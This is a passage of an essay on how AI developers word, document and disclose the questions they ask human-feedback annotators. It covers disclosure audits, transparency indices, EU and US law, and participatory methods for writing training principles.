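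Carelessness may be a more common problem than dishonesty. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) warns that documentation can turn into boilerplate written without thought. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) finds that machine-learning documentation, like older software documentation, is often incomplete or hard to use.

Even careful documentation can contain small mistakes. For *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) had 18 volunteers mark normal and abnormal events in videos, with and without AI suggestions, and published a completed CrowdWorkSheet. In a substantive answer about wording, they explain that they kept the definition of "abnormal" broad (criminal, accidental or catastrophic) to leave volunteers free to judge, and that several researchers checked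 the instructions.

But they also write that they updated the annotation guide after each batch of volunteers, and the sheet contains only one version of the instructions, so readers can't tell which instructions each batch saw. The version on the sheet allows two to four minutes per video, while the paper's main text gives a target of eight to twelve. The discrepancy matters in a study of AI suggestions because people in a hurry may be more likely to accept them. The researchers also answered "No. N/A" when asked whether any perspectives would be harmful to include, although elsewhere on the sheet they say they excluded people from cultures very different from Spain's.

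People make honest mistakes when they reconstruct a process from memory, and annotation software could prevent some of them by saving the wording, version and order that each person saw. Gutiérrez and colleagues did part of this by releasing a log of the AI's suggestions, the volunteers' edits and the time they took. Software can't log why a designer rejected a wording, so someone still has to write the reason down honestly.

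### Who could game a published record?

Annotators who read the record could learn to spot the repeated items and make their answers match. A vendor could train its staff to pass the checks. In a public-input process, a campaign group could tell its supporters which answer to give to each wording. As with attention checks, designers can avoid most of this by keeping the specific items secret until the exercise ends. AAPOR's code similarly allows researchers to tell participants that they can't reveal certain information if doing so could bias the responses.

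Misuse by designers is a harder problem, because a public list of how far each wording moves people's answers would also help anyone who wanted to produce a particular result. But a company that wants to do this can already run its own pilots and keep the results to itself. Publishing the list mainly helps outsiders, who otherwise have little chance of recognising when wording was chosen for this purpose.

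### Do engineers notice more when they have a datasheet?

Documentation is worth doing only if it changes what somebody does. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020; also published as an article in 2021) tested whether datasheets affect what engineers notice. Boyd gave 23 people who worked with machine learning, some of them students, a brief from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour from customers' faces. Participants also received 171 sample photographs, of which 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, received a datasheet as well. Everyone then thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning how to approach the problem.

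Participants with the datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily when trying to understand them. This is encouraging, but it partly shows that people notice what they have just read, because the datasheet stated outright that the data were heavily white and male. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and Boyd thought race and policing might have been on participants' minds more than usual.

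The result supports describing effects in plain words in feedback records. An engineer who reads "this wording moved answers by 11 points" will probably notice a problem that they would miss from the wording alone.

Boyd's experiment tested people who read a datasheet. A feedback record is also supposed to influence the person who writes it, by making them try a second wording or drop one they can't explain. To test that, researchers could ask designers to prepare an annotation task, give a random half of them the blank record first, and count how many in each group pilot more than one question.

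## How much do AI developers disclose, and what does the law require?

Developers rarely publish the questions they ask annotators, and the biggest companies reveal less about how they collect feedback than they did in 2022. Laws in the European Union and the United States have begun to require documentation of training data, but a developer can probably comply with them without publishing any of these questions.

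### What six model families reveal

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, went through the papers, technical reports and system cards (the documents that accompany a new model) for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The audit put ten questions to each family's documents:

1. What objectives should the model meet?
2. Who chose them?
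3. Which objective wins when two of them conflict?
4. What do annotators do: compare replies, rate them, edit them?
5. How did the developer hire, select and train the annotators?
6. Where did the requests come from?
7. Did the developer filter the judgments?
8. How many judgments are there?
9. How did the developer use them in training?
10. Did it publish them?

Chalkidis graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science). Only the early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama came with high-quality information. Only the 2022 InstructGPT paper shared its full labelling guidelines. Anthropic's researchers published excerpts and screenshots the same year, along with about 160,000 comparisons. No other model family in the audit has released its preference data.

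Later documents disclose much less. Meta's paper on Llama 2 (2023) explained that annotators chose between two replies and rated the chosen reply as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. For Llama 4 (2025), Meta disclosed only that it combined human data from vendors with synthetic data. Anthropic reported for Claude 4 that data workers select preferred outputs, but did not report what it asked them. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 does not make clear whether the company used human judgments. For Gemma, Chalkidis found no information on six of the ten questions, although Google's team had written that it followed the methods used for Gemini.

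Annotators need to know whether to favour helpfulness or harmlessness when the two conflict, and the answer would settle our fasting example. In the documents Chalkidis read, OpenAI gave no instruction on this for any model after InstructGPT.

This audit is one researcher's grading of public documents up to September 2025, and leaves out some important developers, such as DeepSeek and Mistral. A grade of 0 doesn't mean a company keeps no records. But a developer could do well on all ten questions without reporting which wordings it had rejected. Even InstructGPT's documentation falls short of the record described in the previous section. OpenAI revised its instructions during the project but published only the final version, so nobody outside the company can match an early judgment to the wording behind it.

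Chalkidis doesn't rule out secrecy as a reason for the decline but puts more weight on other causes: developers now write mainly about reasoning, agents and test results, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and models generate much of the training data that people used to supply. The growth of AI feedback explains why companies write less about annotators, but not why they leave out the AI judge's prompt.

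Open models, whose weights anyone can download, don't disclose much more. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preference data.

### What the transparency index measures

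The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies. Their average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of that fall comes from the method, because the researchers rewrote many indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The researchers had to search for information on the rest themselves, and those companies scored about half as much on average as the ones that submitted reports. But companies did stop disclosing some information. OpenAI, for example, named its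 computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

One indicator, "Instructions for data generation", covers what a developer tells the people who produce its five largest sources of human-generated data. IBM earned this point. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none of the 12 points for data acquisition, which include this one. Meta disclosed its instructions for creating data in an earlier edition but not for Llama 4.

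A company can earn the point on this indicator even if nobody can read the instructions. If a contract forbids a company to disclose something, Wan and colleagues generally award the point as long as the company is clear about the contract. That is fair to a company that has no choice, but it gives companies little reason to negotiate contracts that allow disclosure.

### Why a published rulebook isn't enough

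Companies are much more willing to publish how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and users can compare a model's behaviour with these documents. The index counts them under "model behavior policy", which is worth four points.

| Company | Points for model behaviour policy (of 4) | Points for data acquisition (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 4 | 12 |
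| Anthropic | 4 | 3 |
| Google | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 3 | 0 |

A specification describes the result a company wants, while elicitation documentation describes how the company asked people for their judgments. Suppose a published specification requires an assistant to respect adults' choices about their health and to be honest about the risks. A designer could ask annotators "Which reply better respects the user's choice?" or "Which reply is more honest about the risks?" If one reply gives instructions for a five-day fast and the other advises seeing a doctor, annotators might choose the instructions when asked the first question and the advice to see a doctor when asked the second. Both questions follow from the specification, so a reader can't tell from it which one the company used.

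The gap is smaller when an AI judge's prompt includes the published specification, because outsiders can then read part of the prompt. They would still need other details, such as which passages were included, the order of the replies, and whether the judge could declare a tie.

A specification can also describe a company's aims accurately but not match what its training rewards. If annotators never saw the specification, or saw a simplified version, the reward model learned from judgments that weren't based on the full document. Elicitation documentation would let outsiders look for that mismatch before they see its effects in a finished product.

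### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

For 27 of the index's 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same explanation, that the information is proprietary and withholding it protects the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. For instance, it argued that details about training data could help people poison the data by planting material that corrupts the model. According to Lambert, vendors' default contracts also often forbid customers to release what they buy.

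Competition is the best of these reasons. Annotation guidelines have to set priorities and cover many corner cases, and companies pay a lot to get them right. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, and expects teams to discard a larger share of early batches than of later ones, while they and the vendor work out the requirements. A rival that could read the finished guidelines would avoid some of that expense.

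But this argument is much stronger for some questions than for others. Instructions for grading difficult code may be worth a great deal to a competitor. The question a company asks about risky health advice is worth less to competitors and matters more to the public, so the company could publish that question and keep the coding instructions secret. It could also publish guidelines after retiring the model they shaped. OpenAI released its InstructGPT guidelines in 2022 and by late 2025 was the most valuable private company in the world. One early release doesn't show how much publication would harm a developer today, but this one evidently didn't ruin OpenAI.

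IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than its competitors do, but disclosure may not be as easy for every company. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want to know about a model's data before they build products on it, while people who use a chatbot at home seldom choose one based on the instructions its annotators received. Wan and colleagues found that companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest.

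The risk of poisoning is a weak reason to hide the wording of questions. An attacker who knows which websites a company copies can plant text on them. Knowing what annotators are asked helps an attacker far less, unless the attacker is an annotator, who has already read the question anyway. Detailed guidelines might help someone talk a model into breaking its rules by showing where the difficult cases are, but the specifications that companies already publish do this too. Anthropic and Google also disclose how they protect their models' weights from theft, so both accept that a company can describe a safeguard without defeating it.

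Contracts constrain disclosure, though a company may be able to negotiate them. OpenAI found its InstructGPT annotators through Upwork and Scale AI and still published the guidelines it gave them. A term that forbids releasing a dataset may still allow a company to publish a question that its own staff wrote. Lambert reports that vendors give priority to customers with big budgets and influential brands, so large developers are in a good position to insist on such terms. A new laboratory may have to accept whatever terms it is offered.

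None of these companies lists embarrassment as a reason for withholding its guidelines, but the leak of Meta's chatbot standards shows that it can be a strong motive. Outsiders can't tell whether a company keeps its guidelines private because they are valuable or because they are indefensible.

### What the law requires

If an official read the questions in confidence, the company would have to explain itself to that official without revealing anything to competitors. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach. The table lists the provisions in the main rules that come closest to covering how a developer words its questions.

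| Rule | The closest it comes to wording | Who can see the information | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI, on general-purpose models | "Key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and how the developer obtained and selected its data | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice, a voluntary way for those developers to comply | The methods used to annotate data | The same authorities | Published in July 2025 |
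| EU AI Act, Article 10(2) and Annex IV, on high-risk systems | Design choices, labelling procedures, and assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent" | Authorities, on request | Originally August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
| California's AB 2013, on generative AI | The types of labels in a dataset | Everyone, on the developer's website | Took effect in January 2026 |
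| US federal guidance on "unbiased AI", for language models that agencies buy | Documents about the model and, in some cases, its training after the initial stage | The agency that buys the model | Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures |

Annex XI matters most for AI assistants because it covers the models behind them. It doesn't mention the wording of annotation questions, though an official could reasonably count that wording as a key design choice and ask for the reasons behind it. A developer could write that "trained contractors compared pairs of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness", and nothing in the text clearly requires it to add the question the contractors were asked, the rejected alternatives or any pilot results.

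The public sees much less than the authorities. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, but it mostly covers where the data came from. The code of practice encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documentation but can't require it. When Wan and colleagues wrote, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among those that hadn't signed. The researchers expect the compulsory summary to improve later scores on training data, but their optimism deserves some caution because one of the index's leaders also helped write the code. Even a very good summary of sources could leave out what annotators were told.

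Article 10(2) comes closest to addressing framing. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to examine what their data are supposed to measure. If a company trains such software on recruiters' answers to "Is this person a good fit?", it has to consider whether those answers measure ability or only similarity to the existing staff. A company that took this duty seriously would have to think about how it worded the question.

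Article 10 would not cover most of the annotation discussed here even if every high-risk duty applied in full. A general-purpose assistant isn't a high-risk system merely because many people use it. And if an employer's software supplier builds a screening tool on another company's assistant, the supplier is responsible for the tool's data but has probably never seen the questions that shaped the assistant.

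Anyone can read what a developer posts under AB 2013, but the law requires only a high-level summary. A description such as "preference labels from human reviewers" gives the type of label, and would be equally true whether reviewers answered the balanced question about fasting or the one about a "needless lecture".

The federal guidance concerns what a model produces. The language models that agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and a vendor can try to show that its model qualifies with documents such as a system prompt, a specification or test results. An agency could review all of these without learning that annotators had been told to watch for one ideology, as xAI's were. A vendor under pressure to pass a neutrality test might give its annotators more political instructions, and the guidance would not clearly require it to publish them.

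### Working backwards from the data

Outsiders who can't read the instructions sometimes try to infer from the data alone what a dataset rewards. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of human values from journals in philosophy, ethics and the study of science and technology. Five researchers used the list to label 6,501 texts from Anthropic's public preference data. They agreed well on a shared sample of 200, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team then trained a language model to label the whole dataset and two others. When people checked 500 of the model's labels, they found 84% correct.

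| Value | Share of the 6,501 texts |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the data favour useful information over social and democratic values. Their figures are a reasonable guide to what the conversations are about but poor evidence of what annotators preferred, because the researchers analysed both the replies annotators chose and those they rejected. People mostly ask assistants for information, so information seeking would rank first even if annotators had chosen replies at random.

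The two other datasets have the same problem. For OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, the researchers kept the first answer in each pair whether or not it was the preferred one. The third, Alpaca GPT-4, pairs instructions with a model's answers, and the analysis of it used no human choices between replies. The labelling model also read at most 128 tokens of each text, or roughly 100 words. In a long conversation, the reply that annotators judged comes at the end, so the model may not have read it.

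*What's In My Human Feedback?* presents a method better suited to the task because it looks at the differences between chosen and rejected replies. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a text down into features that a person can often describe, such as "contains a joke". Across seven datasets, a small number of these features accounted for most of what less interpretable models could predict about people's choices. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while annotators in Anthropic's data and in PRISM disliked them. Visitors to LMArena, a website where people vote on competing replies, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples in the Arena data improved safety by 37% with no loss in general performance.

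The method also separates the preferences people express from those a dataset can measure. If both replies in every pair are equally formal, even a million votes won't show whether people like informality. Outsiders can use the method to recover part of a designer's framing, namely which contrasts the designer showed annotators. In the fasting example, they could discover that no annotator saw a reply that combined full instructions with a strong warning.

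The recorded choices alone can't show why Reddit users and Anthropic's annotators disagree about jokes. The two groups are different people, they read different material, and they answered different questions. A Reddit user decides whether to upvote a comment, while an annotator picks the more helpful reply. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. The choices also don't show which wordings a designer rejected or why.

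Both methods also require data that most companies keep private. Researchers can study Anthropic's comparisons because the company released them in 2022, but those comparisons can't show how a developer words its questions today.

Even a complete dataset can mislead people who don't have the instructions. Anthropic asked some workers to pick the *more* harmful reply, and someone who saw only their choices would conclude that they preferred harmful answers.

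## What changes when affected people help write the questions?

A designer can disclose and document every framing and still choose all of them alone. The participation norm gives some of that choice to the affected public, who may think of questions and answers that the designer would not have written.

Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, describe an older experiment in which researchers asked people what they value in a job. When the question came with five possible answers, almost everyone picked one of them. When people could answer in their own words, nearly 60% gave an answer that wasn't among the five. Researchers using only the five-answer version would have seen no sign that answers were missing.

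### Four degrees of participation

Suppose a developer drafts the question "Which reply better protects the user from an unhealthy practice?" for the request about a five-day fast, then invites some people who fast for religious reasons to help improve the question.

- They could comment on the draft. They would probably object to the word "unhealthy", but the developer would decide whether to change it.
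- They could add questions, such as "Which reply would be more useful to someone who is going to fast anyway?" The developer would still decide whether annotators see them.
- They could choose which questions annotators answer, from a list that includes the developer's questions and their own.
- They could hold a veto, so that the developer can't use a question they reject.

The chance to add questions is sometimes worth at least as much as a veto. People who can only reject drafts may settle for the least bad one, while someone who writes a good question can change what every annotator thinks about. The best-known public-input processes for AI have mostly let people comment or add items, and the organisers have made the final decisions.

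### How participants' ideas ranked against the organisers'

In a wiki survey, people respond to one question by choosing between two answers at a time, and they can add their own answers for later respondents to vote on. In 2010 the New York City Mayor's Office used one to collect ideas "for creating a greener, greater New York City". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used another to ask what action is most needed in education.

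The organisers wrote the question and the first ideas. Participants could add ideas in their own words, but the organisers had to approve each one before anyone else saw it. Software chose which pairs of ideas participants voted on, favouring pairs with few votes so that late ideas could catch up. These votes determined the ranking.

| | New York City | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 1,436 | 1,668 |
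| Ideas the organisers started with | 25 | 60 |
| Ideas participants submitted | 464 | 534 |
| Submitted ideas the organisers approved | 244 | 231 |
| Participants' share of the final list | 91% | 81% |
| Participants' ideas in the top ten | 8 | 7 |

Participants' ideas took most of the top places, but they made up most of the list. In New York, 8% of the organisers' ideas reached the top ten, compared with 3% of the participants'. Participants' ideas also scored lower on average in both surveys. They took most of the top places because there were so many of them and their quality varied more. A developer who wants a better question from the public should collect many suggestions and test them, and shouldn't expect a typical suggestion to beat the developer's own draft.

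Some popular ideas mattered to the organisers because of how participants had worded them. The winning idea in New York was "Keep NYC's drinking water clean by banning fracking in NYC's watershed". An official said the office would have talked about protecting the watershed without mentioning fracking, a way of drilling for oil and gas. Salganik and Levy call this an alternative framing. But nobody put both versions to a vote, and a ban on fracking is a more specific policy than protecting a watershed, so the idea may have won because of its content rather than its wording.

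Participants can also write slanted items. One high-scoring idea was about clean drinking water, which few people want to vote against. Another was to plug ships into the electricity grid while they are in port, and its author added that this would prevent as much pollution per ship as 12,000 cars produce. Organisers take back some control if they check such claims and remove loaded words, but if they don't, the most persuasive participants frame the vote for everyone else. Every question should have to meet the publicity condition, whoever wrote it.

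### From public statements to training principles

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used a similar tool called Polis to collect rules for a language model. Polis users vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can submit their own. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, 1,002 US adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

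| Stage | Who controlled it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Researchers | Asked for rules for an AI chatbot, and explained that they wanted it to behave in line with the public's values |
| Examples | Researchers | Wrote 21 "seed" statements, seven of them inspired by principles Anthropic already used |
| New statements | Participants | Added their own after voting on at least 30 others, or on all of them if there were fewer |
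| Moderation | Researchers | Removed duplicate, offensive, confusing and irrelevant statements and reworded others, leaving 275 |
| Voting | Participants | Voted on one another's statements |
| Selection | Researchers | Chose a scoring formula and a cut-off |
| Translation | Researchers | Merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for an AI judge |

Most of the moderation was harmless, such as changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users". But the researchers also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a written principle can't give a model the ability to report anything. That reason is sensible, but the removal also excluded a contested view about what AI systems should do.

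The scoring formula was meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted, and the score of a statement was

P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B).

Suppose group A contains two thirds of the participants. If 95% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement, it has about 83% support overall but scores 0.57. If 86% of each group agree, it scores 0.74. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, a cut-off they chose so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They would have kept the statement with 86% support and dropped the one with 83%. Participants could not reject this formula, which gives each opinion group something close to a veto over the rules.

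A rule that nobody objects to may give little guidance. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticise the process for rewarding vague principles, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". That principle would not help an AI judge choose between two replies about fasting. Other principles were more useful, including one that favours replies accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic's own list had no specific principle on accessibility.

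Turning statements into instructions also changed what some of them required. Participants supported "AI should be respectful", and the researchers rewrote this as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A frank reply can be respectful enough to satisfy the statement, but a judge that must pick the *most* respectful reply will tend to prefer a more deferential one. Merging similar statements affected their weight as well. The public's list includes each idea roughly once, whereas the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's.

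### Asking people for their reasons

Votes don't reveal why people support a rule. To find out, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind held focus groups for *STELA* (2024) with 44 people in the United States from four groups: women, Latina/o/x people, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

Experts on online abuse first listed themes that mattered to each group. A language model generated conversations on these themes, and the researchers picked ambiguous ones for participants to rate and discuss. In each group's first session, a moderator asked what the themes had missed. The researchers used the answers to prepare the second session, so participants could change the material only for the people who came after them.

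Two researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules. For example, a comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental. The researchers then asked experts, not the participants, to check that the rules reflected what people had said. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process wasn't "fully participatory", since participants neither proposed rules nor had full control of the materials.

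The discussions produced reasons that a rating would not have shown. In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years of work had made them ineligible for a scholarship. A participant worried that the chatbot was discouraging someone from higher education based on very little information. The developer could have learned from a low helpfulness score that something was wrong with the reply, but not that the chatbot had assumed too much about the user.

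Klingefjord and colleagues gave participants more control over how others recorded their views. They used a method called Moral Graph Elicitation with 500 Americans, each of whom chose one of three messages to a chatbot. The researchers had selected the messages, which came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

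1. GPT-4, a language model, interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider when it answers.
2. It summarised their view as a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to. The participant could keep editing the card until they were satisfied, which amounts to a veto over the description of their own view.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's.
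4. Other participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers recorded a link from one value to the other.

The result was a map of 85 values and 100 links. The researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to rank the values for each kind of situation. A value ranked higher if it beat other values that had also done well.

The stories are the method's weakest point. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which makes each story a long leading question. They admit that a convincing story might sway people. A simple check would be to show half of the participants a story with the opposite change and count how many approve of it too.

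The interview also limited what could count as a value. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to. In the end, 97% of participants produced a card. The interviews may have uncovered what people cared about behind their slogans, or they may have left people no way to insist that they cared about the rule itself. Participants' reports support the first explanation, since most agreed that their cards expressed what they cared about, and people who had started with ideological statements were no less likely to agree.

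### Vetted briefings and comments on an existing document

Deliberative polls give critics of the organisers some control over the framing. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question experts, and answer the questionnaire again. An advisory group whose members hold differing views checks the briefing materials for accuracy and balance before participants read them. Meta and Stanford University used this format in 2023 for a forum on AI chatbots, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

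Participants in a deliberative poll write questions for the experts, but they don't write the poll questions they answer themselves. Having advisers vet those poll questions is still valuable, because an adviser who favours caution would probably notice a phrase like "needless lecture". But advisers may have no personal experience of the problem, and advisers on both sides of a dispute can miss a consideration that neither side has raised.

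OpenAI has since asked people about its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which OpenAI presented as a step towards much broader public input. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. Respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. *Our approach to the Model Spec* later described this work as one of the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in.

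This is closer to commenting than to writing, although the comments had some effect. OpenAI had already written the document, and it decided which disagreements to act on. Comparing people's views with an existing document is a good way to find rules they dislike, but it is less likely to find a rule that nobody at the company thought of, as with the job survey that offered only five answers.

### "By default" and "if requested"

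PRISM contains 1,500 answers to an open question about how an AI should behave, as well as people's scores for replies. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed these answers in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* and found much that a choice between two replies can't record.

Many people made their rules conditional. One wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and another didn't want aggressive language unless the user had requested it. In the fasting example, an annotator might want the assistant to recommend a doctor by default, but to give instructions if the user says a doctor has approved the fast. If she can choose only between replies A and B, the reward model will learn a simpler preference than the one she has. A designer could ask about each situation separately, but first has to learn that the difference matters to people.

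People also meant different things by the same word, as annotators do with "helpful". Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some of the people who asked for it wanted the AI to follow expert consensus, some wanted it to present all sides, and a few wanted it to include unpopular claims that they thought others would censor.

On other matters people disagreed. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33% against. A reward model trained on a simple majority of their choices would favour the human-sounding reply, even though many opponents might be content with an assistant that sounds human only on request.

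The open question had its own framing, though. It asked people to explain how the AI should adapt to different contexts and gave professional assistance and storytelling as examples. This must have prompted some of the conditional answers, and there is no way to tell how many people would have given one anyway. The answers were also short, averaging 40 words, and people may not mention qualities they take for granted.

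Somebody also has to interpret free-text answers, and two people who classified the same sample agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49). Open questions therefore move some of the designer's influence from the wording of the question to the classification of the answers.

### Who frames the invitation?

PRISM's open question illustrates a basic objection to participation. Designers invite other people to write questions because their own wording would influence the answers. But the wording of the invitation influences the questions people write. If the designers ask someone else to write the invitation, they have to word that request too, so someone always frames the task.

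The objection is correct, but it only shows that participation can't make a question neutral. Participation can still reduce one party's control if the early choices matter less as the process continues, or if other people can check those choices. In New York, the organisers wrote all of the first 25 ideas but only two of the final top ten, so they had much less control over the ranking than a closed list would have given them.

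The evidence from *Collective Constitutional AI* is less clear. The researchers thought it unlikely that their 21 seed statements made a material difference, since 275 statements remained after moderation and mainly early voters would have seen the seeds. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. In their pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed out-of-scope rules. The seeds evidently influenced what people thought the task was, as the researchers intended.

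An organiser could measure this influence by randomly splitting the participants in half and giving each half a different invitation, for example one with seeds about safety and one with seeds about free speech. If the two halves produced similar rules, the choice of seeds would matter little. Very different rules would show that the seeds had strongly influenced the rules, and the organiser could then publish both lists or combine the invitations and start again.

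Organisers can also divide the work. One group of participants could write the invitation, another could moderate the suggestions, and an outside body could review a sample of the rejected ones. Each group would still make framing choices, but none would make all of them, and each would know that others could see its work. *Collective Constitutional AI* took a useful step in this direction by publishing the anonymised input and code, which lets anyone who dislikes the cut-off try another.

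The developer still decides whether to hold the exercise and whether to use the results, so critics can accuse even a well-designed process of being token participation.

### Who turns up, and what does it cost?

The New York and OECD surveys were open to anyone who heard about them, so their results describe only the people who chose to respond. Participants could also contribute as much as they liked. Keeping only ten votes from each person and dropping everyone who cast fewer would have removed about three quarters of the votes.

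*Collective Constitutional AI* used a sample that matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers couldn't match on race because the recruitment company's tools didn't allow it. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because their pilots had produced poor data. This probably improved the statements, but it removed part of the affected public, which includes people who have never used a chatbot.

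Even a representative sample may include few of the people who know most about a question. In Moral Graph Elicitation, the researchers found 60 interviews in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers see this as a sign that their method can find relevant experience without choosing experts in advance. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one topic.

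For the fasting question, a general sample of 500 might include only a handful of people who have ever gone five days without food. A developer could recruit such people directly, as Bergman and colleagues did with their four groups. But each of those groups had only nine to 12 people, and 12 women can't be expected to represent all the views that women hold. Because the two approaches have different weaknesses, a developer could ask small groups to write questions and a large sample to choose among them.

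Participation is expensive per person but can be cheap compared with the rest of an annotation budget. STELA paid its participants $150 each, or $6,600 in total, which is little more than 1% of the $500,000 that Lambert calls a small annotation contract. The experts, moderators and researchers added to STELA's cost. Moral Graph Elicitation took the typical participant 15 minutes and used about 35,000 tokens of model input and output per person. Once participants have helped write a question or guidelines, annotators could use them for thousands of comparisons.

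### Keeping the answers comparable

If participants keep improving the questions, answers from different weeks may not measure the same thing. In a wiki survey, someone who votes on the first day can't have seen an idea added on the last day. Salganik and Levy use a statistical model to estimate how early voters would have voted on ideas they didn't see. The model assumes that opinions of each idea follow a bell curve, which is a poor fit for an idea that half the respondents love and half hate.

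People also change some of their answers to controversial questions when the wording stays the same. Participants in one of the studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* did this even though they were about 99% consistent on easy cases. So if a designer rewords a controversial question and a few people change their answers, the new wording may not be the reason.

The order of the questions can cause similar trouble. To save time, some systems use an algorithm to choose the question that should reveal most about a person, given their earlier answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that these systems assume question order doesn't affect people's preferences. In simulations that violated this and other assumptions, the algorithm sometimes did no better than picking questions at random.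 Participants who help write a list of questions should therefore also have a say in how the software chooses from it.

Deliberative polls avoid most of these problems by using the same questionnaire before and after the discussion, but participants then can't improve it. A developer could instead let people write and test questions first, then fix the wording before the main collection starts. It could also keep giving its old question to a random tenth of the annotators. Suppose 60% of that group chose the fasting instructions last month and 60% still do, but only 49% of the annotators who get the new question choose them. The developer could then be fairly confident that the difference came from the wording and not from a change in the annotators.

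### Does the trained model behave differently?

*Collective Constitutional AI* provides the best evidence, because the public's rules became part of the question that an AI judge answered. The researchers trained one model with the public's rules and another with Anthropic's, and kept the rest of the training the same. About half of the concepts in the two sets of rules overlapped.

The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and people found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But it was more likely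 to decline questions of political opinion. Human raters found one model slightly less harmful, but the paper labels this result inconsistently, so it is unclear which one.

The experiment shows that different rules can produce a different model, but not that the public had to write those rules. The public's list emphasised objectivity more, and more of its rules encouraged good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Anthropic's staff could have written a list like that. The researchers also chose some of their prompts because they expected the two models to respond differently, and they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its rules.

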